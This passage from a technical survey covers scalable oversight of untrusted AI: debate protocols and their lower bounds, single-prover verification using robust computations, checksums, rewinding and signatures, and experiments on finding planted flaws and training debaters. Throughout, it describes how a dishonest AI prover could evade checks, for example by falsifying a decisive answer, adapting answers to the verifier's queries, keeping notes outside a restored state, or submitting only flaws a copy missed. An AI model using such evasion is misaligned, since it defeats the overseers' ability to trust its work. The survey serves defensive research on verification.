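Rejecting Alice after one loss assumes that the human answers are always right. If people misjudge 1 per cent of the final questions at random, an honest Alice has an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 191 debates. A developer can fix this with little extra work by asking several more people each question that went against her, but this doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Wrong verdicts may also do disproportionate harm in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that there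 are learning problems in which each wrong verdict causes the learner to make many mistakes.

### Gains over prover-estimator debate

The new protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately, whereas the guarantee of prover-estimator debate held only on average. Suppose again that Alice is wrong about 500 of 10,000 contracts, that each contract comes with a three-level argument, and that ρ is at most 4. A developer who holds 191 debates about each contract should catch about 475 of the 500 errors, and the chance of missing an error is the same for typical and unusual contracts. This holds however the developer chose the 10,000 contracts.

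Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice wins every debate if she can break up her claim with a low enough ρ and answer all the subclaims. Bob follows the same procedure whatever Alice's strategy. If the rule for combining subclaims is explicit, an ordinary program could play Bob in the new protocol.

This greatly reduces the computation that the theorems allow for. In the earlier example with six subclaims per claim, ten levels and a ρ of 2, the bound on the size of the estimator exceeded 6 × 10¹⁸. In the new protocol, about 3,070 debates are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching a false answer. Each debate requires ten calculations, each involving at most 63 blocks, the number of non-empty subsets of the six subclaims.

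But the number of blocks doubles with each added subclaim, so 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ blocks. This doesn't matter for a majority vote, because all the affirmed papers play the same role and a simple division gives ρ. If the rule is irregular and there are many subclaims, Bob may be unable to solve the linear program as written. The protocol works best with few subclaims or a simple rule.

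The human effort needed for training improves less. In prover-estimator debate, the payoffs of an honest and a dishonest Alice also differed by an amount of order 1/ρᵈ, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* estimates that a developer needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. Both protocols need one human judgement per debate.

The RSA-2048 argument fails at the first step. Alice says that none of 1,000 intervals contains a factor, and her conclusion depends on all 1,000 answers, so ρ is 1,000 and Bob objects. Nobody has to find the factor. Secretly knowing it doesn't help Alice either, though it could have helped her in prover-estimator debate. But she would lose in the same way if the number were prime and she argued that it was, interval by interval.

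### A lower bound on the search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* left open whether its stability condition was necessary or a better protocol could also handle sensitive arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can find flaws substantially faster than theirs if querying human judgement is the only way to learn about it.

Their theorem's assumptions favour the protocol. Bob is honest and cooperates with the judge, so the two count as a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, can ask Alice anything, and can choose each query to human judgement based on earlier answers. The theorem limits only the number of these queries, m.

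Suppose that ρ is at least 4 at every claim in a tree with three levels. For any checker, there is then a second possible set of human judgements that reverses the verdict on the main claim but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/64. A checker who is right 95 per cent of the time in both cases must accept at least 95 per cent of the time in one and at most 5 per cent in the other. The difference is 90 percentage points, so m must be at least 0.9 × 64, which means 58 queries. In general, a checker with an error probability of ε needs

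m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

The protocol needs 191 queries in this example, about 3.3 times the minimum. That ratio depends on the error probability but hardly on the depth of the argument, which is why Li and colleagues call the protocol optimal.

The proof uses the first form of the linear program. At one level, Alice affirms 66 of 99 papers. However the checker distributes its queries, some group of 17 affirmed papers receives, on average, no more than 17/66 of the queries. Suppose people would judge those 17 papers differently and everything else stays the same. This would reverse the majority, but the checker can notice only by asking about one of the 17. With two queries, its chance of asking about one is at most 2 × 17/66, or about 52 per cent.

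With more levels, the proof starts with a group of subclaims that the checker rarely examines, then takes a rarely examined group within each of them. The share of the checker's attention falls by a factor of at least ρ at each level. The bound of order ρᵈ also follows from the theory of composed functions in Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013). Li and colleagues adapt it to a debate in which the whole argument is visible and the checker can choose its queries as it goes.

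This lower bound applies to each argument separately and depends on that argument's own ρ, whereas many lower bounds show only that some instances of a problem are hard. A claim with a sensitive argument may still be easy to check, because Alice may have a less sensitive argument for it. The bound also requires each basic claim to be a different question for the human judge. If all 99 subclaims depended only on whether one dataset is reliable, a single query would settle them all.

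The bound covers Bob's queries as well as the judge's, so it isn't directly a limit on human time. Doubly-efficient debate can work with one human answer even when every step must hold, but only because Bob predicts all the others, and in the theorem each prediction counts as a query. Bob could similarly save human time in the new protocol by rehearsing debates against a copy of Alice, predicting the human answer at the end of each, and bringing the judge only a debate he expects to win. The judge might then need to answer only one question, but Bob would still need on the order of ρᵈ rehearsals.

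### Which assumption would have to go

The result implies that a new protocol can't bring the number of queries below order ρᵈ by adding rounds, changing the payoffs or asking Alice better questions. For a derivation with a million indispensable steps, ρᵈ is a million, so a checker that can only query human judgement has to make on the order of a million queries. This applies to the long physics arguments from the OpenAI experiments to the extent that each step was indispensable.

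All earlier theoretical work on debate assumes that human judgement is a black box, and Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up this assumption. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier gains when it can work with the formula behind the answers. The equivalent for human judgement would be something like reading the code that implements it, which they consider implausible.

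Weaker assumptions might be enough. For example, Chen and colleagues give a single-prover protocol that needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The protocol also assumes that the prover has limited computing power. Any database can be written as such a polynomial, but nobody has shown that human judgement has a comparable structure.

Another possibility is to exploit the limits of Alice's computation. In the lower bound, Alice can use any strategy, however much computation it takes, but a real model's computation is limited. Li and colleagues suggest that a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice might be able to exploit this, but they don't have a protocol that does.

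In the theorem, Bob also knows nothing about human judgement except the answers to his queries. Before a debate starts, a trained model has already learned a great deal about how people judge, and it may recognise the kind of step that usually goes wrong. Barnes suggests a protocol that detects when debaters understand an argument well enough to find its flaws quickly, which would have to rely on such knowledge. The lower bound doesn't rule out this protocol, but its designers would have to say what the debaters know and how a judge could tell that they know it.

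## Checking a single untrusted AI

Most of the debate protocols so far rely on a second AI that argues for the truth whenever the first one doesn't. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on such an opponent. Guan and colleagues add that an honest debater gives the judge a powerful AI on its side, while oversight matters most when nobody knows which AI to trust, if any. Both groups therefore study protocols with one prover and a verifier that accepts a claim only after checking it.

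### An output that depends on every answer

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol with a single prover can efficiently verify every computation that consults an oracle when the oracle is a random function. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, which Chiesa and Guan also co-wrote, this holds even if the protocol only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

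The contract review with 50,000 small judgements shows why. Suppose a contract passes only if every judgement is favourable. If they all are, an honest prover can convince the verifier. Now suppose only judgement 31,207 is unfavourable. A dishonest prover can run the honest prover's program with that judgement entered as favourable. The program then sends the messages it would have sent about the good contract, so the verifier can notice a difference only by asking for judgement 31,207 itself.

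If the verifier always accepts the good contract and accepts the bad one with probability at most 1/3, it must ask for that judgement with probability at least 2/3. The same is true of every other judgement, so on average the verifier asks for at least two thirds of them, or about 33,000. Extra rounds don't help, and neither does cryptography, because the dishonest prover needs hardly more computing power than the honest one. Here, fractional block sensitivity equals the number of answers.

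### Robust computations

The argument fails if a wrong verdict requires many wrong answers. Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. An early wrong answer may change which questions are put to the oracle later. The definition counts a later answer as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually put to the oracle.

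If the contract review were 0.1-robust, a record that led to a false verdict would contain more than 5,000 wrong answers, and 29 random checks would find one with 95 per cent probability. But the verifier also has to confirm, without reading the record, that it contains the right questions and leads to the claimed verdict.

The main tool is a proof of proximity. This is an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long input. In exchange, it has to reject only inputs that differ from every acceptable one in a large share of their entries. If the computation fixes all its questions in advance, the protocol has three steps:

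1. The prover carries out the computation, records every question and answer, and gives a proof of proximity that the record leads to a yes. The verifier ends this step with a list of entries it wants to see.
2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle to check the answers.
3. The prover gives an ordinary interactive proof that the computation really asks those questions. The oracle plays no part in this step, because the questions depend only on the input.

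Suppose the true verdict is no. A prover that passes steps 2 and 3 has, with high probability, sent entries of the true record, so the proof of proximity was in effect about that record. By robustness, the true record differs in more than a fraction ε of its entries from every record that leads to a yes, so the proof of proximity rejects it with high probability.

In most reviews, later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, if an expert says a clause limits liability, the reviewer may then ask about the clauses it refers to. Chen and colleagues sort these questions into levels, so that each question depends only on answers from earlier levels, and use a proof of proximity for each level. But robustness protects only the final verdict, not the choice of questions, so a few false answers at the first level could produce very different questions at the second. The prover could also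 decide which answers to falsify after learning what the verifier asks to see.

To close the gap, the prover must send a checksum for each level at the start. A simple checksum for a list of yes-or-no answers is the sum of the positions of the yeses. Suppose that there are seven answers and the true yeses are at positions 3 and 5, so the sum is 8. Changing the answer at position i raises or lowers the sum by i:

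| Answer changed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 | 14 | 15 |

All eight sums are different, so if the prover states a checksum of 10 and its list contains at most one false answer, the second answer must be the false one. The checksum commits the prover to one list without the prover having to send it. Chen and colleagues use a checksum based on error-correcting codes that does the same for larger numbers of false answers. Their checksum gets longer as the number of false answers it must allow for increases.

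A cryptographic version replaces the checksums with a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole record that lets the prover reveal single entries later. This version is faster but secure only against provers with limited computing power. The table gives the resources needed for a computation with n input bits and ℓ questions in d levels, where D is the length of the longest chain of gates. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the extra work needed to reduce the soundness error.

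| Protocol | Verifier's time | Queries to the oracle | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions fixed in advance | εℓD + 1/ε + n | 1/ε | D |
| Robust, questions in d levels | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | d/ε | dD |
| Robust, with cryptography | 1/ε + n | 1/ε | A fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | n | 1 | Logarithmic factors only |

A computation that tolerates 10 per cent of answers being wrong also tolerates 0.1 per cent, so the designer can choose a smaller ε than necessary. Suppose there are 50,000 questions fixed in advance and D = 20. An ε of 0.1 then requires about 10 queries and 100,000 steps of work, while an ε of 0.001 requires about 1,000 queries and 2,000 steps, not counting the work of reading the input. The larger ε is usually better when people answer the queries, because their time costs far more than a computer's.

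### Oracles with algebraic structure

The last row of the table covers computations that need not be robust. It assumes instead that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, so the oracle also has values at points the computation never queries.

Suppose the oracle computes x² + 1 modulo 101, and the computation queries it at x = 3 and x = 5. The correct answers are 10 and 26. The prover describes the queries by G(t) = 3 + 2t, which gives 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. It describes the answers by F(t) = 4t² + 12t + 10, which gives 10 and 26 at the same points. If the answers are right, F(t) equals the oracle's value at G(t) for every t.

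The prover commits to F and G, and the verifier then picks a random t, say 7. G(7) is 17, and the oracle's value at 17 is 88, which matches F(7). To claim 27 as the second answer, the prover would need a different F. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so a random t exposes the false answer with probability at least 99/101. In the full protocol, a cryptographic proof also shows that the computation with these questions and answers outputs 1.

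A single query can therefore expose one false answer among millions, though the impossibility argument rules this out for arbitrary oracles. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. For a database, someone the verifier trusts would have to supply the values at the extra points. Human judgement has no values at such points, and the proof of IP = PSPACE fails with oracles for the same reason.

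### Restoring the AI to a saved state

Checksums and hashes stop the prover from adapting its record to the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues use a simpler method that works when the verifier controls the machine that runs the AI. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks the next question. They call this kind of protocol a rewindable interactive proof.

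Suppose the AI has worked out a long record but not sent it. If the verifier asks for entry 17 and then entry 40, the AI can make up an entry 40 that fits what it said about entry 17. If the verifier first resets the AI to its state before the question about entry 17, its answer about entry 40 can't depend on that question. The AI then answers as if it were reading from a fixed record. Cross-examination in debate uses the same idea when a debater questions separate copies of the opponent.

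The prover claims that a computation outputs a certain result, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover writes down a claimed answer to every question for the oracle, carries out the computation with these answers, and encodes the whole record. The code spreads each piece of the record over many symbols, so two valid encodings differ in many places.
2. By restoring the prover before each question, the verifier reads a few symbols. It checks that they belong to something close to a valid encoding of a record that leads to the claimed result.
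3. The verifier picks about 1.8/ε questions at random, recovers them and their recorded answers with the prover's help, and puts them to the oracle. One mismatch is enough to reject.

If the claimed result is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Two of the checks can each fail with probability 1/12, and the random questions can all miss the false answers with probability 1/6, which adds up to 1/3. The verifier can lower this bound by repeating the protocol.

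The theorem covers a computation with n input bits, m output bits and S gates that is ε-robust on the given input. The verifier reads the computation's description once, in time roughly proportional to n + m + S. After that, each check takes about n + m + 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of 1/ε queries. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation plus about 1/ε, compared with only a polynomial bound in the protocols of Chen and colleagues. The theorem requires questions to the oracle to be short, so it doesn't apply if the oracle has to judge a whole contract at once.

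Soundness fails if the prover has memory outside the restored state. An AI agent that can write to a file, a database or a website could record the first question there and read it after the verifier restores its state. The verifier therefore has to control everything the AI can write to, which is easier for a model on a sealed machine than for an agent with internet access. The snapshot must also include the source of the AI's random numbers.

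Rewinding can also tolerate a larger soundness error than the cryptographic proof systems now in use. Provers in those systems can try repeatedly in private until they find a false proof that passes, so the systems are designed for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, so 2⁻⁴⁰ is adequate. When Guan and colleagues converted one of the existing systems, Flock, to rewinding, its prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, though their test involved no oracle.

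### An experiment with up to 67 million questions

For their main experiment, Guan and colleagues trained a digit classifier like the six-pixel judge in the 2018 MNIST experiment. The oracle receives a view (six nonzero pixels of an image) and a digit, and answers yes if the classifier picks that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random views of one image and outputs yes if more than half the answers are yes.

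Guan and colleagues ran the protocol on 50 images, with between 2⁸ and 2²⁶ views of each, or 256 to about 67 million.

| Views | Median queries by the verifier | Time for direct evaluation | Verifier's time as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 0.064 μs | 6,976 |
| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 14.9 μs | 46.2 |
| 2²² | 76 | 953 μs | 1.17 |
| 2²⁴ | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 15.51 ms | 0.12 |

The number of queries hardly changed because it depends on the robustness, not the number of views, and the median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. The verifier was also faster than direct evaluation from about seven million views upward. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation at the larger sizes.

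The timings understate how much time the verifier could save, because the classifier's answers were already in a table and looking one up took a fraction of a nanosecond. If a person needed five seconds for each answer, the verifier would require about 6 minutes of human work instead of 21 even with 256 views. With 67 million views, direct evaluation would take more than ten years of uninterrupted work, while the verifier's 80 queries would take less than 7 minutes.

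However, the verifier barely needs a prover for a majority vote. A robustness of 0.30 means that at least 80 per cent of the views agree on the right output, so the verifier could ask about random views and take the majority. About 125 queries would match the protocol's soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The experiment shows that the protocol can run with reasonable resources, but it saves few queries compared with this sampling. A prover should help more when a computation has many stages and simple sampling can't reveal its output.

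The experiment also doesn't measure how common robustness is, because Guan and colleagues kept only the first 50 test images for which the computation accepted the right digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8 with 256 views.

### Robustness on real tasks

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a verdict that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They are describing what a good review should look like, and they don't measure how robust actual reviews are. One could test this roughly by taking some of the tasks in this literature, applying the obvious rule for reaching a verdict, and counting how many wrong answers could reverse it.

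| Task | Rule | Fewest wrong answers that reverse the verdict | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound contract | All 2,000 clauses must pass | 1 in 2,000 | 1,900 |
| A company that broke no law | None of 300 pages may show a breach | 1 in 300 | 285 |
| A modelling assumption | Most of 99 papers must support it, and 66 do | 17 in 99 | 15 |
| A digit in the experiment | Most views must agree | About 30% | 9 |

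Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues motivate their protocols mainly with the first two tasks, and neither task is robust under the obvious rule. Chen and colleagues themselves require every passage of the contract to be correct, and whether a company broke a law can depend on a single email. A verdict that the work fails may be more robust, because a contract with hundreds of bad clauses still fails if the reviewer misjudges a few. But a developer mostly needs protection against work that wrongly passes.

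Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This protects against scattered mistakes but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose the review asks 21 people for each of its 50,000 judgements and still requires every majority to be favourable. The record now has 1,050,000 answers, and 11 false answers on the same judgement are enough to reverse the verdict. Finding one of them with 95 per cent probability takes about 250,000 random checks, five times the original number of judgements.

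The size of the groups makes little difference. If the verdict depends on each of 50,000 judgements, and each judgement has its own group of questions, falsifying one group, only 1/50,000 of the record, reverses the verdict. Robustness requires a rule under which no single judgement is decisive, as in the vote among papers. Redundancy can't supply such a rule when one bad clause makes a contract bad.

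As in doubly-efficient debate, an honest AI would in practice have to predict what people will say. If 1 per cent of its predictions are wrong, at least one of 76 checks will expose a mistake in about 53 per cent of runs. Under the published test, the verifier will then reject a correct result, even though the computation can tolerate that many mistakes. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would need more checks to keep the same soundness error.

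The signed-oracle protocol in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* is a third way around the impossibility result, and it needs neither robustness nor algebraic structure. The oracle digitally signs each answer. The prover collects the signed answers and gives a short cryptographic proof that they lead to the claimed output. The verifier needs only the public key for checking signatures. This works for every computation, provided the signer is trustworthy and keeps the signing key private.

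The protocol saves the verifier's time but not the oracle's. An AI can predict a person's answer but can't forge the signature, so someone still has to make and sign all 50,000 judgements. Signed answers are therefore more useful for laboratory measurements or database entries that already exist than for reducing the human work in oversight.

### Formal definitions and labelled examples

Some tasks need no oracle because a program can define the right answer. A developer can train a model to prove that its answers to these tasks are correct. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum call such systems self-proving models. Chen and colleagues describe the model as giving an answer and then convincing a verifier that it is correct through an interactive proof.

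Soundness holds in the usual sense, so the verifier rarely accepts a false answer. Completeness holds only on average over the kinds of questions the model is meant for. A poorly trained model may therefore fail to prove correct answers, but soundness still holds. The approach works only for tasks that already have an interactive proof, which excludes any that depend on an unrestricted oracle such as human judgement.

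*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) covers tasks that are impractical to specify formally. Its main example is checking whether a program matches a description in ordinary language. The prover and verifier are both neural networks, and the verifier learns how to question the prover by training on examples whose correct verdicts are known.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's comparison of protocols, a verifier that exchanges many messages with a single prover can check answers to problems in PSPACE, and with two provers it can check answers to problems in NEXP. In an earlier design, where the prover sends only one message, the verifier can check answers to problems in NP. Hammond and Adam-Day also prove that the best outcome of training in that design need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa. They designed their own protocols with the aim of making the best outcomes correspond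 to valid proof systems again.

There is less reason to trust a learned verifier than a fixed one. Training normally minimises average error on the examples, but safety depends on the worst case. A verifier that is right about most programs may still accept a few that a prover designed to fool it. Training also needs correct labels. In scalable oversight, these are difficult to obtain or unavailable for the hardest cases, so the verifier would have to learn from easier ones.

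### Running the opponent's program

Single-prover protocols and debate are closely related. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* includes a proof from October 2026 that a debate with an efficient honest opponent collapses to a single-prover protocol in which the verifier itself runs the opponent's program.

The new protocol is complete because an honest prover in the debate can win against any opponent, including this one. It is sound because the debate already guaranteed that the honest opponent defeats every dishonest prover. The collapse has two conditions:

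- The honest opponent must run in polynomial time. The result doesn't cover debates whose honest opponent needs more, such as those in the PSPACE theorem of Irving and colleagues.
- The verifier must take on the opponent's costs. If the judge made q queries and the opponent p, the verifier makes up to q + p, and its running time is of the order of both their running times together.

Because of the second condition, the collapse can eliminate the saving that debate was meant to provide. In a doubly-efficient debate about the 50,000 judgements, the judge needs one human answer and Bob predicts the others. A verifier that takes over Bob's role would need up to 50,001 answers from the oracle, as expected from the impossibility result. It could use an AI's predictions instead, but would then have to trust that AI.

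The protocol of Li and colleagues keeps its saving when the rule for combining subclaims is explicit and simple, because the verifier can then play Bob's part without consulting the oracle. It still needs only 191 human answers in the example with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a second AI. Prover-estimator debate doesn't allow this substitution in practice, because nobody knows an efficient way to construct the Bob that its theorem requires.

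## Tests for hidden difficulty

The protocols with strong guarantees all put conditions on the argument. For example, its steps must be short enough to write out, or its conclusion must hold even if a few sub-answers are wrong. When the rule for combining subclaims is explicit, a program can check how sensitive the conclusion is to wrong sub-answers, as Bob does when he objects that an argument is too sensitive. But a developer working with a real model and task often has no explicit rule, and can't tell by reading forty subquestions whether one of them is as hard as the original question, so the developer has to run experiments to find out.

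Tests of a judge need to cover the steps towards finished work as well as the finished work itself. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that the steps can be hard to check even when the finished work is easy to check. Suppose an AI model has to set the switches of a logic circuit so that the circuit outputs 1. Anyone can check a finished setting by running the circuit once. But if the model sets one switch at a time, a judge may have to reject any choice that makes success impossible. Deciding whether a choice still leaves a solution is NP-complete, even if there was a solution before that choice.

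A good choice has a short proof, namely a complete setting of the switches that works, but to show that a choice is bad, a critic has to rule out every way of setting the remaining switches. If a fast critic never rejected a good choice and caught even a small share of the bad ones, it would give an efficient randomised method for every problem in NP, which most theorists think is impossible. Splitting the task into single choices replaces one easy check with many hard ones, and only testing the individual steps would reveal this.

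### Planted flaws

In the most direct test, an experimenter inserts an error at a known step of a sound argument, gives the altered argument to a model that hasn't seen the original, and records whether the model finds the error. The test must also include some sound arguments, because otherwise a model could get a perfect detection score by rejecting everything. The model should be about as strong as the one that wrote the argument, since the two sides in a debate are often copies of the same model.

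Success on short arguments is weak evidence of success on long ones, so the experimenter should also vary the length. If a model finds the error in 60 per cent of 20-step arguments but only 6 per cent of 200-step ones, its success rate is inversely proportional to length, as it would be with a fixed number of random checks. If the rate stays near 60 per cent, the model has a better way of locating errors than random checking.

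Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets for research of this kind:

| Dataset | Material | Where the flaws come from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions in mathematics, science, engineering and finance | GPT-4 corrupted a correct solution, and the researchers reviewed it |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics | GPT-4 drafted a misleading solution, which experts usually revised |
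| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical exam questions | GPT-4's own mistakes |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | Models argued for both the right and the wrong answer |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 put a bug into a correct program |

For the GPQA questions, Recchia and colleagues asked the experts for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet. They then tested five models released between October 2024 and February 2025. Each model had to decide whether a solution was correct and, if not, identify the first error:

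| Model, on GPQA Diamond Plus | Flawed solutions rejected | Correct solutions accepted | First error identified in flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 58.1% | 65.4% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 55.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 37.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 65.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 54.2% | 31.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 62 per cent of the correct ones, so much of its apparent skill was a tendency to reject solutions whether or not they were correct. A judge who followed its verdicts would reject most sound arguments. Identifying the error is better evidence of understanding, and every model identified errors less often than it rejected flawed solutions.

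Part of that gap comes from the scoring. A Claude model decided whether each description matched the expert's, and people can disagree about which error comes first. To estimate the effect, Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct and flawed solutions side by side. Even then, its description of the first error matched the expert's only 73.8 per cent of the time on the GPQA questions, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65.4 per cent was close to the practical maximum under this scoring. On the TheoremQA questions, the match was 92.6 per cent with the correct solution, while the best of the five models reached 74.7 per cent without it. The models' own limits may explain this larger gap.

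Models can be better judges than humans. On the medical questions, o3-mini identified the experts' main objection in 66.2 per cent of the flawed answers, compared with 34.4 per cent for the baseline clinician. Lojban was the clear exception, where the experts did much better than every model.

Python650 comes closest to a test between equals. Recchia and colleagues asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to put subtle bugs into working programs, and ran each program on test cases to confirm that it now failed. They then asked the same model to judge whether the programs were correct by reading them, and kept 325 whose bugs it had missed.

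These 325 programs show that a model can produce errors that a copy of it will miss. Because the researchers selected the programs, the sample doesn't show how often GPT-4 misses its own bugs. A dishonest debater with time to rehearse could filter its arguments in the same way and submit only those that a copy had passed. A model may therefore find planted flaws much more often, on average, than it would find flaws in such an opponent's arguments.

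Only some judges found the bugs hard to detect. When o3-mini judged the same set, it rejected 97.8 per cent of the faulty programs and accepted 96.5 per cent of the correct ones, performing about as well as human programmers. GPT-4o rejected only 57.9 per cent of the faulty ones. Whether difficulty is hidden thus depends on the judge, and a developer can use a stronger model to expose it only if that model is trustworthy.

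Errors are harder to find when the conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues also tested explanations that reached the correct verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 23.6 per cent of them and human programmers in 26.4 per cent. Both scored about 60 per cent on a broader set that included wrong verdicts. The programmers may have scored low because the experts' labels are ambiguous, or because readers often find an error by working backwards from a conclusion they know to be false.

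None of these datasets reproduces an obfuscated argument. Most of their planted errors are in solutions to exam-style questions, and many are mistakes an expert can point to. In the 2019 physics debates, neither side knew where the flaw was, and the arguments had dozens of branches. A closer test would have a third party plant the flaw and hide its location from both debaters. It would then measure how much computation the honest side needs to find the flaw as the argument grows.

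### Debates between trained models

Recchia and colleagues recount that Khan and colleagues (2024) and Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges generally did better after a debate between language models than after hearing a single model argue for an assigned answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) had found a similar advantage with human debaters. Most of this evidence came from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories that the judge couldn't read in full. A debater with the text could refute a false claim by quoting from it, so finding the flaw took little search. Kenton and colleagues also tested judges on mathematics, coding and logic, but only one of their datasets, a synthetic one, recorded where the errors were. For the rest, it was hard to tell whether the winning debaters had found real errors.

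Prover-estimator debate was designed to deal with obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it, again using QuALITY. Each debate began with a passage of up to several thousand words, a question about it, and the claim that one of the listed answers was correct. Larger commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and settled the final subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

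Both players started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per claim. They updated the estimator every round but the prover only every fifth round, following the theoretical recommendation that the estimator adapt faster than the prover.

The estimator's training minimised its Brier score, the squared difference between the probability it gave and the truth. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the subclaim is true and 0.81 if it is false, and an estimator that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Training rewarded the prover for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for breakdowns that led to correct answers. A penalty discouraged it from moving too far from the original model.

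Neither player learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout training without steadily improving, and its accuracy, averaged over five rounds, stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou also measured how far the prover's behaviour had moved from the original model's, and that distance barely changed. They think an untrained prover would have performed about as well.

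Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator put most probabilities near 0.5, even though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not match what training optimises. This is sound as a general point, because the theorem applies when the players are close to equilibrium, and gradient-based training, which adjusts a model in small steps towards higher reward, may never bring them there.

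Guan and Hou also call the failure structural and not merely a result of small scale, but their experiment can't establish this. The guarantee for an honest prover assumes that the prover has the correct answer to every subclaim and can give a stable breakdown. A model that can't write relevant subclaims meets neither condition. Since the prover barely changed, the experiment also can't show what a prover that learned would converge to. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among the limitations, and they didn't measure obfuscation.

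In a successful training experiment of this kind, the estimator's probabilities should become more accurate, and the prover should earn more from true claims than from false ones. A failure could mean that the rewards favour the wrong behaviour, that the judge's verdicts are noisy, or that the models are too weak. Guan and Hou propose a sequence of experiments that would separate these explanations. Researchers would first check that the judge gives consistent verdicts and that the subclaims follow from the claims above them. They would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities were accurate, and only then train both players together. Deep debates with hidden flaws would come last.

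### Checking the critic's reasons

A critic can reject a flawed argument for a reason unrelated to the flaw. Shao, Luo and colleagues encountered this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) when they trained a model to verify mathematical proofs. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any errors, and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps, or 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Its reward was originally 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is a mathematical expert's.

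Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its third step is wrong. A verifier that also gives 0 but objects to a correct fifth step receives the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted rating, so an invented error could reduce the reward to zero even if the score was right.

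On proofs held back from training, the second check raised the average quality of the verifier's critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. Even the gain in quality is somewhat uncertain, because the meta-verifier that measured it had also supplied the training reward. The verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly. Ratings from experts would be stronger evidence.

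A second check still helps an overseer, because confirming a specific objection is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports an error, the meta-verifier reviews it several times and takes a majority vote.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this review, the proof receives that score.
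4. If no analysis reports a valid error, the proof receives a 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or out of the dataset.

This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks.

Step 4 treats a failed search as evidence that no error exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a single analysis is to find an error if there is one. If the chance is 5 per cent and the analyses are independent, 64 of them will all miss the error less than 4 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, they will all miss it about 94 per cent of the time, and the procedure will usually label the flawed proof as rigorous. Copies of one model may also miss the same kinds of error, so real analyses are not fully independent.

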